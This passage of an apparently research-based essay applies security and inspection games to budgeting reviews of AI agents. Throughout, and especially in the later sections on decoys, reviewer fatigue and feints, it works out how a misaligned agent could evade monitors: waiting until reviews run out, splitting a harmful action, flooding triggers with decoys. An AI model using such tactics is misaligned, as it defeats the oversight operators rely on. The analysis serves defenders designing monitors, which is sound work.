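The Los Angeles airport has used ARMOR, a system based on these games, since August 2007. According to *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, the system randomises the checkpoints on the roads into the airport and the routes of dog patrols in the terminals. The police can override its schedule, and it alerts them if their changes seem to make the schedule less random. A similar system, IRIS, assigns U.S. air marshals to flights.

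The Coast Guard's PROTECT system began scheduling patrols in Boston in April 2011. An, Shieh and colleagues (2012) describe in *PROTECT* how they built it. A firm of risk analysts valued each target by factors such as economic damage and loss of life. The first design treated every target as a separate stop, but this required travel times for hundreds of pairs of targets and seemed to micromanage the crews, so the team grouped nearby targets into patrol areas. The team also modeled several kinds of patrol activity, rather than just guarded or unguarded targets, with longer activities more likely to stop an attack. They assumed that attackers tend to choose better targets but make mistakes.

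Patrols became less predictable under PROTECT, according to the patrol records. Before PROTECT, patrols were frequent on one day of the week and rare on another, and crews visited the more valuable areas inconsistently. Afterwards there was no quiet day, and crews covered the valuable areas steadily. A Coast Guard team playing attackers judged that deterrence had improved. Crews also began to report illicit activity, after no documented reports before, but they had started receiving better patrol guidance at the same time, so we can't credit the schedule alone.

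Some users thought the randomisation was broken because no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in a 60-day test. If each of 60 patrols is equally likely to start at any of 24 hours, about two hours will have no patrols on average. Anyone who reviews an agent's actions at random should expect similar complaints about gaps. They may be tempted to fill the gaps by hand, which could make the reviews more predictable.

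Nobody has shown how many attacks these systems prevented. Their developers wrote in *Security Applications* (2009) that ideal controlled experiments are often impossible in a deployed setting. The claimed savings are also hard to verify. Kim, Choo, Neoh and Tambe write in their 2026 proposal for AI oversight that security games have saved the U.S. government over $100 million. One of the two studies they cite, *Assessing the Benefits and Costs of Homeland Security Research* (2020), estimated the combined net value of ten Coast Guard research products at about $385 million, with a range from $54 million to $877 million. Its examples include explosives detection and hurricane forecasts as well as cheaper harbour patrols, and many of its inputs were highly uncertain.

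The deployments show that large organisations can run a randomised schedule for years and that it removes obvious patterns. The argument that it also stops attackers relies mostly on the theory and the judgement of the mock attackers.

### A proposal to use security games for AI oversight

Tambe helped develop ARMOR, IRIS and PROTECT. The 2026 paper proposes three uses of the same approach in AI and lists the main difficulties of each.

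One use is checking the human feedback that companies train models on. Some annotators may corrupt their answers on purpose, and Kim and colleagues cite evidence that poisoning 1 to 5% of such data can noticeably change a model's outputs. The defender would commit to a random audit of the data, concentrating on the most influential samples and annotators. But to set the payoffs, it would have to estimate how much each corrupted sample would harm the finished model. The data are also noisy and change over time, and annotators may collude.

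Another use is dividing evaluators among subjects such as coding, medicine and law before a model's release. Mistakes in coding may be common but fairly harmless, while those in medicine may be rarer and much worse. Kim and colleagues say the payoffs should therefore reflect rare disasters more than average error, which makes them hard to measure. Human experts and weaker models also make different kinds of mistakes, and there is no common framework for treating them as guards in the same game. Many tasks have several connected parts, so it isn't clear what should count as one target. There is also little data on real attackers.

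They also suggest using the games to decide which model should handle which task, since models differ in cost and reliability. The attacker would be someone looking for tasks assigned to a weak model, or a stand-in for the worst case. The method would have to work in real time, with an open-ended set of tasks and payoffs that could change quickly, and companies would have to learn how risky each model is as they go.

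The paper has no experiments, but it calls for test environments in which researchers could try these ideas. Kim and colleagues say that the evaluation game could continue as ongoing monitoring after release, which is close to the problem of a monitoring budget. However, their attackers are mainly people and institutions, and they don't work out the case where the opponent is an AI agent choosing its own actions.

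### What counts as a target when an agent chooses actions?

An agent's possible actions can't all be listed the way a port's targets can, so a practical choice is to treat each type of action as a target. The coverage of a type is then the chance that the monitor reviews any given action of that type, and the budget needed for that coverage depends on how many such actions the agent takes.

Suppose a turn of 100 actions has 4 database commands, 10 outgoing messages and 86 code edits. One of them is harmful, and it would do damage of 10, 6 or 2 depending on its type. The defender has 5 reviews, and a review always recognises harm. Reviewing 5% of everything would let the agent do 9.5 of damage on average with a database command. The best plan reviews about 56% of the database commands, 27% of the messages and none of the edits, which reduces the damage to about 4.35. Reviewing all four database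 commands and one message is worse, at 5.4, because the agent would use a message. (These numbers are invented, and the method is carried over from security games without any test on agents.)

This plan assumes that the numbers 4, 10 and 86 are fixed. That assumption is reasonable for airport terminals, which an attacker can't add, but an agent can issue extra harmless database commands to reduce the share that five reviews will cover. It may also be able to put a dangerous command inside a code edit that runs later. In that case the edits are worth more than 2, and leaving them unchecked would be a serious mistake.

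Harm can also depend on a combination of actions. In *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources* (2017), Wang and Shroff give the example of a computer network in which knocking out either of two machines causes 39 units of damage, but knocking out both splits the network and causes 238. Adding the separate values would give only 78. Using the true value raises the probability of defending that pair from 0.34 to 0.63. The OpenAI model that split an authentication token and rejoined the pieces later is comparable because neither half looked very dangerous alone. The defender should treat the whole sequence as the target there, but the number of possible sequences grows too quickly to list them all.

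An agent might also attempt several harmful actions in one turn. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025) shows that finding the best commitment against several attacks in sequence is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Solvers can often handle cases of practical size, so the computation is less of an obstacle than not knowing the targets.

### Where would the payoffs come from?

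The Coast Guard could pay analysts to estimate the value of bridges and terminals. An operator could similarly ask its engineers how bad it would be if an agent deleted a database or sent out a password. Their answers would depend on context, because deleting customer records is much worse than deleting a test file. A model could score each action instead, but the judges in Apollo Research's study sometimes gave the same session very different ratings.

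Such errors can substantially increase the attacker's gain. Suppose the defender in the three-target example thinks B is worth 6 when it is really worth 12. With coverage of 0.625 on A and 0.375 on B, the attacker would get 7.5 by attacking B. Knowing B's true value, the defender could have limited the attacker to about 5.45.

The attacker's payoffs are even harder to know. A misaligned agent's goals may be obscure, and an outsider might want passwords, money or just disruption. The attacker's attitude to risk also matters. In experiments with data from a national park, *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) found that more risk-averse attackers spread their attacks over more targets, which changed the best patrols.

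A defender can plan for the worst case without knowing the attacker's payoffs. It uses only its own losses and treats the game as zero-sum, as PROTECT did at first for simplicity. With losses of 20 at A, 3 at B and 1 at C, the defender covers A with probability 0.87 and B with probability 0.13. Its average loss is then at most 2.61, whatever the attacker wants. The plan based on the attacker's payoffs had an expected loss of 1.875, but the loss would average 7.5 if the attacker chose A. Because the goals of AI agents are uncertain, the worst-case plan looks like the better starting point for them, though it still needs good estimates of the defender's own losses.

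It also needs an estimate of how often reviews fail. If a guard in the original example stops only 80% of the attacks it meets, the best coverage of A rises to about 0.69 and the attacker's payoff rises from 3.75 to 4.5.

Information about the attacker is most useful when the attacker loses something by being caught. So far it has lost nothing. If it would lose 11 and could also choose not to attack, a single guard with coverage of 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16 would make the attacker lose on average from any attack. Even C now needs some protection, because an attacker whose alternative is to do nothing and get 0 would otherwise attack it. A misaligned agent that expects retraining after a failed attempt may be in roughly this position, but an outsider who can try again tomorrow probably isn't.

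These calculations assume that the defender places its guards once and the attacker then strikes once. But an agent acts many times, and it may notice when the monitor uses a review. The defender therefore also has to decide how many reviews to save for later.

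## If inspections are limited over time, when does a violator act?

Deciding how many reviews to save for later resembles a problem that researchers have studied since the Cold War. In an inspection game, an inspector spreads a limited number of inspections over time and a violator chooses when to break the rules. Inspection games are the closest solved model of a monitoring budget that runs down. Their solutions are theorems about idealised players, so real violators may behave differently.

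In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) considered treaties that let an inspector examine a fixed number of items or events. Under a nuclear test ban, for instance, the events could be tremors, each of which might be an earthquake or a secret explosion. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) call Dresher's model probably the first genuine inspection game in the open literature.

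### The choice in each period

The game has n periods and m inspections, with m smaller than n, and the violator breaks the rules at most once. As Ferguson and Melolidakis explain in *On the Inspection Game*, the violator knows m and learns of each inspection as it happens, so it can count how many are left. The inspector can discover a violation only by inspecting in the same period, and such an inspection always detects the violation and ends the game. For an AI agent, a period could be a trigger and an inspection a review.

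Suppose an undetected violation is worth 1 to the violator, a detected one costs it b, and staying legal throughout gives it 0. Let w(n, m) be the violator's expected gain when n periods and m inspections are left. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, describes each period as a small game with four outcomes, shown here as gains to the violator:

| | Violator stays legal | Violator acts |
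|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | w(n − 1, m − 1) | −b |
| Inspector does not inspect | w(n − 1, m) | 1 |

This description is recursive, defining the value of a game through the values of shorter games. The recursion stops in two cases. If no inspections are left but at least one period is, the violator acts safely and gains 1. If there are at least as many inspections as periods left, the inspector can inspect in every remaining period, so the violator stays legal and gains 0.

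Neither side can afford to be predictable. If the violator were sure to stay legal, the inspector would save the inspection, and if the inspector were sure to save it, the violator would act. The inspector therefore inspects with a probability p that makes the violator's two choices equally good:

p·w(n − 1, m − 1) + (1 − p)·w(n − 1, m) = (1 − p) − pb

With two periods and one inspection, the left side is p, because the violator gains 1 in the last period if the inspection has been used and 0 if it hasn't. Solving p = 1 − p − pb gives p = 1/(2 + b), which is also the violator's expected gain. If b = 1, the inspector should inspect in the first period with probability 1/3. These values then go into the equation for three periods, and so on.

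*Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) describes a one-period game in which the inspector hesitates because each inspection costs money. Here inspections cost no money, but each one the inspector uses leaves one fewer for later.

### Ten periods and three inspections

Von Stengel solved the recursion for any number of periods and inspections. Write C(n, i) for the number of ways to choose i things out of n, and define

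s(n, m) = the sum, for i from 0 to m, of C(n, i)·b^(m − i).

The inspector then inspects the current period with probability s(n − 1, m − 1)/s(n, m), and the violator's expected gain is C(n − 1, m)/s(n, m).

One example has ten periods, three inspections and b = 0, which means that a violator who is caught loses only its chance to succeed. Then s(10, 3) is 120 and s(9, 2) is 36, so the inspector inspects the first period with probability 36/120, or 0.30. The violator's expected gain is 84/120, or 0.70. The inspector is equally likely to choose any of the 120 possible sets of three periods.

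When b = 0, the probability of inspecting is the number of inspections left divided by the number of periods left. In the earlier example with five reviews, if it is known in advance that there will be ten triggers, the monitor can review the first with probability 5/10, the second with probability 4/9 if it reviewed the first or 5/9 if it didn't, and so on. Every trigger then has a 50% chance of review, and the monitor doesn't have to hold any actions until the turn ends.

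Now let b = 1, so that the violator loses as much by getting caught as it gains by succeeding. Then s(10, 3) = 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176 and s(9, 2) = 1 + 9 + 36 = 46. The inspector inspects the first period with probability 46/176, or 0.26, and the violator's expected gain falls to 84/176, or 0.48. The table applies the same formulas to some later positions in the game.

| Periods left | Inspections left | Probability of inspecting now | Violator's expected gain |
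|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The second and third rows show how much an inspection that finds nothing helps the violator. When the violator stays legal in the first period, its expected gain falls to 0.43 if the inspector does not inspect and rises to 0.61 if the inspector does. The inspector has to accept this loss some of the time, because a violator that knew the first period would not be inspected would act then.

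When the penalty is heavier, the inspector can inspect the first period less often. With b = 10, it inspects that period only 9% of the time, and the violator's expected gain is about 0.03.

### A violator that counts inspections

With b = 1, the inspector could still draw three of the ten periods at random, with every set of three equally likely. How well this works depends on what the violator sees. The next table gives the violator's best expected gain against three schedules, assuming it knows the rule but not the result of the draw.

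| Schedule | Violator picks its period in advance | Violator watches the inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Always inspect the first three periods | 1 | 1 |
| Any three periods, all sets equally likely | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Von Stengel's probabilities | 0.48 | 0.48 |

A violator that picks its period in advance succeeds against the equal draw 70% of the time and is caught 30% of the time, for a gain of 0.40. A violator that watches the inspections can wait until it has seen all three and then act without risk. It gets this chance whenever the last period is not inspected, which happens 70% of the time, and it is never caught because it otherwise does not act.

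Von Stengel's probabilities prevent this by making inspections more likely near the end. Calculated at the start of the game, the chance of inspection is 26% in each of the first seven periods, 28% in the eighth, 36% in the ninth and 52% in the last. A violator who waits for the inspections to run out then gains no more than one who acts at once.

If the inspector knew that the violator couldn't watch, the equal draw would be better, at 0.40. Avenhaus and Krieger prove that whenever getting caught carries a penalty, the violator benefits from being able to watch. In this example the benefit is 0.08.

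A misaligned agent may resemble the violator that watches the inspections, while the outsider behind a hijacked agent is closer to the one that picks its period in advance. A defender who doesn't know which adversary it faces does better with von Stengel's probabilities, because switching to equal probabilities improves the defender's result by 0.08 if the adversary can't see the reviews but worsens it by 0.22 if it can.

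### Why the violator waits for the last inspection

At these probabilities, the violator is indifferent in every period between acting and waiting. Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that this indifference effectively disappears when the inspector can commit to its probabilities. Ferguson and Melolidakis note that this assumption suits arms control, where the inspector can announce a random inspection plan but a country planning to cheat can't realistically do the same.

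Maschler also dropped the assumption that the game is zero-sum. An inspector usually prefers no violation to one it catches, because a catch means the threat of inspection failed to deter the violator. Von Stengel extended Maschler's result to several violations. The inspector commits to the same probabilities as before, using something like a roulette wheel. The violator then waits until no inspections remain before violating.

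As in security games, a very small change in the probabilities breaks the tie. In the example with b = 1, raising the first-period probability from 0.26 to 0.27 lowers the gain from acting immediately to 0.46, while waiting still gives 0.48.

This violator's chance of success is the chance that the inspections run out before the last period, which is again 0.48. For example, the inspector inspects periods 1, 2 and 3 with probability 46/176 × 9/46 × 1/9 = 1/176. The factors cancel in the same way for every other schedule that uses all three inspections before the last period, so each has probability 1/176. There are C(9, 3) = 84 such schedules, so the inspections run out in time with probability 84/176, or about 0.48.

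The inspections usually run out late, if at all. The chance that all three have been used is 10/176, or 6%, after five periods, 20% after seven, and 48% after nine.

An impatient violator that acts in the first period has the same average gain as a patient one, but it succeeds 74% of the time and is caught 26% of the time. A defender who mainly wants to prevent harm is therefore better off if the violator waits, although the defender then never catches it. While inspections remain, a patient violator's record looks the same as a harmless agent's, so a long run of clean reviews is weak evidence that the agent is safe.

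This pattern does not hold without commitment. An inspector that expected legal behaviour would be tempted to save its inspections, and the violator would then act. Both sides therefore randomise, and the inspector catches some violations that commitment would have deterred. If the inspector loses 0.5 from a caught violation and 1 from an undetected one, von Stengel's formulas give it an expected loss of 0.84 without commitment and 0.48 with it. The violator's gain is 0.48 in both cases.

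Software can draw the random numbers, so committing to random inspections should be easier for an AI monitor than for a treaty inspector. But the operator still has to follow the draw after a hundred uneventful reviews, when skipping the next one would seem like a harmless way to save budget.

Two of the assumptions are doubtful for AI agents. The first is that the defender prefers no violation to a caught one. A defender could learn enough from catching a misaligned agent to prefer a catch to a turn without a violation. In the single-violation game, if a catch is worth more than b to the defender, the defender should want the agent to try early and could encourage this by inspecting slightly less often. The second assumption is that the system fails open. If it fails closed, the agent gains nothing by waiting for the reviews to run out.

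### Violations that nobody saw

So far the violator has wanted to act only once. Von Stengel allows up to k violations, at most one in each period, and their rewards may differ. In his example, a violator steals nuclear material in several steps, and the last theft is the most valuable because it completes a bomb. If the inspector catches the violator, the game ends, but the violator keeps what it gained from earlier violations.

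The violator's expected gain rises with the number of violations it intends. With ten periods, three inspections, b = 1 and a reward of 1 for each violation, the gain is 0.48 for one intended violation, 0.80 for two and 1.19 for seven. The inspection probabilities are the same in all three cases because their formula contains only n, m and b.

This independence matters because the inspector doesn't find out whether a violation took place in a period it skips, so it can't know how many are still to come. In most games of this kind, its best plan would depend on its beliefs about what it missed. Here it needs to know only how many periods and inspections are left. Likewise, a defender that reviewed 5 of an agent's first 50 triggers wouldn't have to guess what happened in the other 45.

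The reason is easiest to see when the violator wants to act only once. If it has already succeeded, nothing the inspector does now matters, so the inspector can plan as if the violation were still to come. A similar argument works when the violator wants to act as often as possible, because it will keep trying whatever has happened so far. For the cases in between, von Stengel found no simple intuition and regards the algebra as the best explanation.

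He also proves that the independence holds only if the loss from being caught is a fixed multiple of the reward at stake, so that a violation worth ten times as much carries ten times the penalty. Suppose instead that the penalty is always 1, the first violation is worth 1 and the second is worth 10. With two periods and one inspection left, the inspector should inspect now with probability 0.33 if the first violation is still to come and 0.48 if it has already happened, but an inspector that missed the first violation can't tell which probability to use.

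Penalties for AI agents probably don't have the required form, because an operator that shuts down or retrains a misaligned model imposes much the same loss whether the agent leaked one file or a whole database. A defender who suspects that small undetected steps are leading to a much larger one should therefore review at a higher rate than the formula gives for the first step.

### If the agent continues after a catch

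The advice to save inspections for later also depends on the game ending when a violation is first caught. But in Claude Code and Codex, the agent can continue after a denied action until it reaches the denial limits.

Ferguson and Melolidakis solve a version in which play continues after the inspector catches a violation. A company has truckloads of toxic waste and can dump one in the river each day. It pays a fine of 1 each time it is caught, while legal disposal costs q per load, with q between 0 and 1. If there is a load for every day, the inspector should inspect with probability q each day, as long as it has inspections left and more days remain than inspections. This probability doesn't depend on the number of days. With 20 days, one inspection and q = ½, the inspector should have a 50% chance of inspecting on the first day. In von Stengel's game with b = 1, that chance would be about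 5%.

The difference comes from what an inspection achieves in each game. In the dumping game, the company can do only a day's worth of harm at a time, and the threat of an inspection is as useful today as next week. In von Stengel's game, the violator can save its one violation for an unguarded period, so the inspector has to keep inspections for the end. A defender facing many small, separate harms can therefore use its reviews early, but one worried about a single catastrophic action has to save some for the end.

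### Reviews that miss harm

It is unrealistic to assume that an AI monitor catches every violation it inspects. Rinderle extended the game with one violation to inspections that can make mistakes, and Avenhaus and Krieger give a full solution for inspections that sometimes miss a violation. If an inspection misses a violation with probability β, a violator that acts during an inspection loses b with probability 1 − β and gains 1 with probability β, so its average loss is b(1 − β) − β.

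As long as this average loss is positive, the earlier formulas still hold with it in place of b. With ten periods, three inspections, b = 1 and a miss rate of 20%, the average loss is 0.6, and the violator's expected gain rises from 0.48 to 0.56.

The solution changes when the miss rate exceeds b/(1 + b), or one-half if b = 1. The violator then expects to profit even from acting during an inspection, so it is certain to act at some point. The inspector can only spread its inspections evenly, and the violator's expected gain is 1 − (1 − β)(1 + b)m/n, or 0.76 at a miss rate of 60%.

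If the reviewer is as inattentive as the testers were late in Anthropic's approval study, β is about 0.95 and the violator's gain is 0.97, close to the 1 it would get with no inspections. A review by such a person would make acting unprofitable only if the penalty for getting caught were more than 19 times the value of success. Improving the reviews would therefore help this defender more than improving their timing.

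### False alarms in inspection games

Inspection theorists also study false alarms, but they use the term for a mistake in the review itself, not in the first check that triggers it. In their models, an inspector examines a period with no violation and wrongly reports one.

Avenhaus and Krieger assume that a wrong report leaves both sides worse off. They solve the problem for any number of periods, but only for one inspection. With more inspections, the violator's best choice in the final periods depends on how many wrong reports it would risk by staying legal, so there are many more cases to consider. They conclude that a general solution seems infeasible.

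*Playing for time* (2005) includes both kinds of mistake in a game where the violator gains more the longer the inspector takes to discover the violation. This game would fit an agent that leaks data for days better than one that deletes a database in a second. It has some equilibria in which the violator is certain to act and others in which it is certain to stay legal.

### When the number of periods is unknown

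All the probabilities above require the inspector to know n. For an agent, n might be the number of triggers in a turn, which the monitor has to estimate. The harm from a wrong estimate depends heavily on whether it is too high or too low.

Suppose the inspector has three inspections, b = 1, and a schedule for ten periods that uses all three by the end of the tenth. If there is an eleventh period, a violator that expected it can wait until then and act without risk, which raises its gain from 0.48 to 1. If the inspector instead plans for fifteen periods and there are only ten, it may finish with inspections unused, but the violator's expected gain is only 0.63. A defender who is unsure how long a turn will last should therefore plan for a long one.

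Another option is to fix the rate of inspections instead of the number. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set an overall frequency and use a public random device to choose the inspections. If the inspector inspects each period independently with probability 0.3, it makes three inspections in ten periods on average. With b = 1, the violator's gain is 0.40, which is better for the defender than the 0.48 from a fixed budget of three. The gain stays at 0.40 even if the violator watches, because it can't use past inspections to predict future ones and the inspector never runs out. But the inspector will need more than three inspections about 35% of the time, and more on average in a longer turn, so a fixed rate works only if someone will pay for the extra reviews.

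Von Stengel also proposes, but does not solve, a game in which a random number of "suspicious events" replaces the fixed number of periods. This would be closer to a monitor that reviews triggers, but it would still leave the number of events to chance. Dresher had already warned that a violator might tamper with the events from which the inspector samples. An AI agent could do this by creating decoys, which add events and may also use up inspections. The games solved here don't allow this, so the violator can only wait for the inspector to spend its budget.

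## How much does an adversary gain by raising false alarms first?

An agent that can set off triggers whenever it likes can surround a harmful action with harmless decoys that compete for the same reviews, without waiting for the defender to use up its reviews. How much the agent gains depends on how the defender chooses which triggers to review and on what a reviewer learns from a decoy.

### Forty decoys against five reviews

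In the running example, a turn has ten triggers, one of them harmful, and the monitor reviews five at random. If the agent adds k decoys, the monitor draws its five from 10 + k triggers, so it reviews the harmful one with probability 5/(10 + k). That is 0.50 with no decoys, 0.25 with ten and 0.10 with 40. (The numbers in the running example are invented, not measured from real agents.) To get back to 0.50 against 40 decoys, the defender would need 25 reviews, which is one more review for every two decoys.

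We have assumed so far that the reviewer approves every decoy they review, but they might notice that the task gave the agent no reason to take that action. Let d be the probability that a review of a decoy exposes the agent, meaning that the reviewer realises the alarm was deliberate and the operator stops the turn before any harm. The agent then escapes only if the monitor doesn't draw the harmful action and none of the reviewed decoys exposes the agent.

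With 40 decoys, the monitor fails to select the harmful action for review 90% of the time, and in those cases about four of its five reviews go to decoys. If d = 0.05, the agent survives those reviews with probability 0.81, so it escapes with probability 0.90 × 0.81, or about 0.73. If d = 0.20, it survives them with probability 0.41 and escapes with probability 0.37, which is lower than its 0.50 probability of escaping without decoys.

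| Decoys | Chance that the monitor reviews the harmful action | Escape if d = 0 | d = 0.05 | d = 0.10 | d = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| 90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.35 |

Forty decoys stop helping the adversary when d reaches about 0.14. This break-even point changes only a little with the number of decoys, from about 0.17 for a single decoy to 0.13 for an unlimited number. More generally, with n ordinary triggers and B reviews, a first decoy helps only if d is below 1/(n + 1 − B). With 100 ordinary triggers and five reviews, that limit is about 1%. The harmful action would already escape review 95% of the time, so a decoy would add some risk of exposure and almost no protection. Decoys are therefore most useful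 against a defender that reviews a fairly large share of the triggers.

The first of two important assumptions is that exposure stops the harm. If the monitor reviews actions only after they have run, it recognises a decoy too late to prevent the harm, though the risk of exposure may still deter a misaligned agent.

The second is that each reviewed decoy gives an independent chance of exposing the agent. If all 40 decoys are of one kind, and a reviewer either sees through that kind or doesn't, then five reviews are hardly better than one. The agent would escape with a probability of about 0.90 × (1 − d), and the break-even point would rise from 0.14 to about 0.44. The judgements would be more independent if different reviewers, or models from different companies, checked the triggers. A reviewer could also compare the triggers with one another, since five pointless actions in a row are more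 suspicious than one.

### Asking why an alarm occurred

A reviewer who asks only whether an action did harm will clear every decoy, because decoys are harmless. In that case d is zero and more decoys are always better for the agent. The reviewer also needs to ask why the alarm occurred, including whether the task required the action and whether the agent has already done it several times with no result. Monitor instructions in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) include a similar question about whether an agent is timing its changes to avoid scrutiny.

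*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a study of how language models handle security alerts, notes that many alerts are benign triggers, in which the detection rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate. An analyst can dismiss such an alert only after checking the local context, which makes the review longer. A decoy differs from a benign trigger only in its motive, so the reviewer needs at least as much context to recognise one.

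Suppose these slower reviews recognise a decoy with probability 0.20, but the defender has time for only three of them instead of five quick ones. The agent then does best to send no decoys, and it escapes 70% of the time. Against five quick reviews that never recognise a decoy, it could send 40 decoys and escape 90% of the time. The slower reviews are therefore better against an agent that uses decoys well, but worse against one that never uses them, because it would escape five quick reviews only 50% of the time.

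Honest agents also do pointless things. If reviewers mistake 5% of ordinary false alarms for decoys, an operator who stops the turn each time will stop about 23% of honest turns in which five false alarms are reviewed. It would therefore be sensible to respond to a suspected decoy with more reviews before treating it as proof of bad intent.

Some security teams already count repeated alarms as evidence. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, describes risk-based alerting, in which software adds up the risk associated with each user or machine and alerts an analyst when the total passes a threshold. Vendors report far fewer alerts in their documentation, but few peer-reviewed studies have evaluated the method. If it were applied to an AI agent, each decoy would raise the agent's own risk score. An agent that knew the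 threshold could stay just below it, but that would at least limit the number of decoys.

### Decoys that tire the reviewer

Decoys can also make each review worse without using up a fixed number of reviews. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with a reviewer who catches every harmful action in the first 25 requests. After that, the reviewer's chance of catching one falls by two percentage points per request, until it reaches 20%. The attacker hides one malicious action behind a stream of harmless requests.

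The result depends on how much of the filler reaches the reviewer. When the first check sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the malicious action succeeds 40% of the time with 50 filler actions. When it sends 26%, the attack doesn't succeed until about 100 filler actions, and it needs about 250 to reach its maximum success rate of 80%. Turan calls this headroom because a patient attacker can still exhaust the reviewer.

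The simulation probably makes the less cautious first check look better than it is, because in it the malicious action always reaches the reviewer. On the 125 labelled actions that Turan used to measure the first check, it could catch every dangerous action only by sending nearly everything to the reviewer. A check that sends on 26% of the safe actions would therefore let some dangerous ones through unreviewed. The simulation also uses an assumed fatigue curve, not one fitted to data from people, so it shows how the attack could work but not how many decoys would tire a real reviewer.

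Huang and Zhu (2021) model a related problem in industrial security, where operators watch for attacks on equipment such as power plants. In *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*, an attacker floods an operator with feints, which are fake attacks that set off alerts, and each new alert interrupts the inspection of the last. Huang and Zhu propose software that highlights only some alerts, such as every second or third, so that the operator can finish checking each one. In one of their cases, hiding some alerts lowers the risk, but hiding too many raises it again. If missing any alert would be very harmful, it is better for the operator to look briefly at as many as possible.

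But the model generates feints and real attacks at random. An attacker who knew that the software highlighted every third alert could make the real attack the second alert, which would not be highlighted. Highlighting alerts at random, at the same average rate, would remove that opportunity.

In a second model, *RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) gives the attacker a budget of $270 per 24-hour shift to divide between feints and real attacks. If a feint costs a tenth as much as a real attack, the risk to the defender keeps rising with the share of feints. If it costs half as much, the attacker does best with roughly equal numbers of each. An adaptive rule for hiding alerts reduces the risk by up to 20% in their simulations, but it doesn't help when feints are cheap and make up more than 80% of the attacks. Raising the price of feints, like raising d in the decoy example, gives the attacker a reason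 to send fewer. An AI agent's decoys may take only a little computation, so the defender probably has to rely on exposure instead.

### When the monitor must decide on the spot

A monitor that has to decide on each trigger as it arrives, instead of drawing from the full list, faces a stricter limit. If up to N actions may set off triggers, the triggers all look alike, and the monitor can review B of them, no rule can guarantee every position in the sequence more than a B/N chance of review.

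The proof is the same as for ten triggers and five reviews. In a turn where all N triggers occur, the review probabilities add up to at most B, so at least one position has a probability of B/N or less. An agent that knows the rule can find that position, put the harmful action there and fill the earlier positions with decoys. The agent doesn't have to fill the later positions, because the monitor decides whether to review each trigger before any later ones occur.

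The defender can achieve this limit by choosing B of the N positions at random before the turn begins and reviewing a trigger only if its position is among them. Every position then has exactly a B/N chance of review, no matter how many decoys come before it.

Watching the reviews doesn't improve the agent's chance of success against this rule. As in the inspection game without a penalty, the next trigger's chance of review is the number of reviews left divided by the number of positions left. On average, that chance stays the same as the agent waits, so the agent's chance of success is at most 1 − B/N. Watching does let the agent avoid acting when a review is likely.

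In the running example, any of the 100 actions might set off a trigger, so the guaranteed chance of review is 5/100, or 0.05. The harmful action would have the same chance if the monitor waited for the full list and the agent filled it with 90 decoys. But the agent would have to take all 90 decoys, and risk exposure, to get the chance that low. Under the rule that draws positions in advance, the chance is 0.05 even if the agent takes no decoys.

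That rule also leaves most of the reviews unused in an ordinary turn. With ten triggers, it uses an average of half a review out of five. A rule designed for exactly ten triggers uses all five, but an agent is then certain to escape review if it makes the harmful action the eleventh trigger. The defender could compromise by spreading half the reviews over the first ten positions and half over the other 90. The early positions would then have a 25% chance of review and the later ones about 2.8%. Compared with the even spread, this raises the chance of reviewing a harmful action in a quiet turn but lowers it when the agent raises a flood of false alarms first.

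The bound rises if N is smaller. If the operator stops the turn after 20 triggers, five reviews can give each position a 25% chance of being checked, but some honest jobs will stop early. The bound also depends on the triggers looking alike. If the monitor can distinguish the more dangerous ones, it can give them more of the reviews, although the agent will then try to make its decoys look dangerous too.

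### How much should an attacker spend on misdirection?

Troops used for a military feint can't join the main attack, a drawback that the decoy example leaves out. In *Feints*, Hendricks and McAfee (2006) ask how an attacker should divide its forces when the defender expects to be misled.

The attacker has one unit of force and divides it between two places, sending x to place a and 1 − x to place b. The attacker knows which place matters more. The defender doesn't, and sees only a signal that points to a or b before dividing its own unit of force. The signal points to a with probability p(x), which rises from 0 when the attacker sends nothing there to 1 when it sends everything. If only one place matters, the attacker's payoff is its force there minus the defender's. In the general version, the payoff is the weighted sum of this difference at both places, with weight q on a and 1 − q on b.

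The solution depends on how strongly the signal responds to the division of forces, and p(x) = x is the boundary between noisy and revealing signals. A signal is noisy if p(x) is closer to ½, a coin toss, than x is, and revealing if p(x) is farther from ½ than x is. A revealing signal usually points to whichever place receives more force.

When the signal is noisy, even a small diversion makes the evidence much less clear. The attacker always feints, but it uses less than half its force for misdirection. The signal is still somewhat informative, so the defender sends somewhat more force to the place it indicates.

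When the signal is revealing, a small feint has little effect because the larger force still reveals the real target. A large feint in every attack would also fail, since the defender would learn to defend the opposite place. The attacker therefore randomises. Sometimes it sends its whole force to the real target, and sometimes it uses more than half on a feint and attacks with the rest.

In the extreme case, the signal always identifies the larger force. To produce a false signal, the attacker then has to send just over half its force to the wrong place, leaving about half for the real target. The table gives the attacker's approximate payoff when only one place matters.

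| | Defender ignores the signal and splits evenly | Defender sends ¾ to the place indicated | Defender sends everything there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker sends everything to the real target | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Attacker feints with just over half its force | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A defender who always trusts the signal loses 0.50 to a feint, and one who always ignores it loses 0.50 to a direct attack. Sending three-quarters of the monitoring budget to the place the signal indicates limits the loss to 0.25 in both cases.

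### Why a defender who isn't fooled still loses

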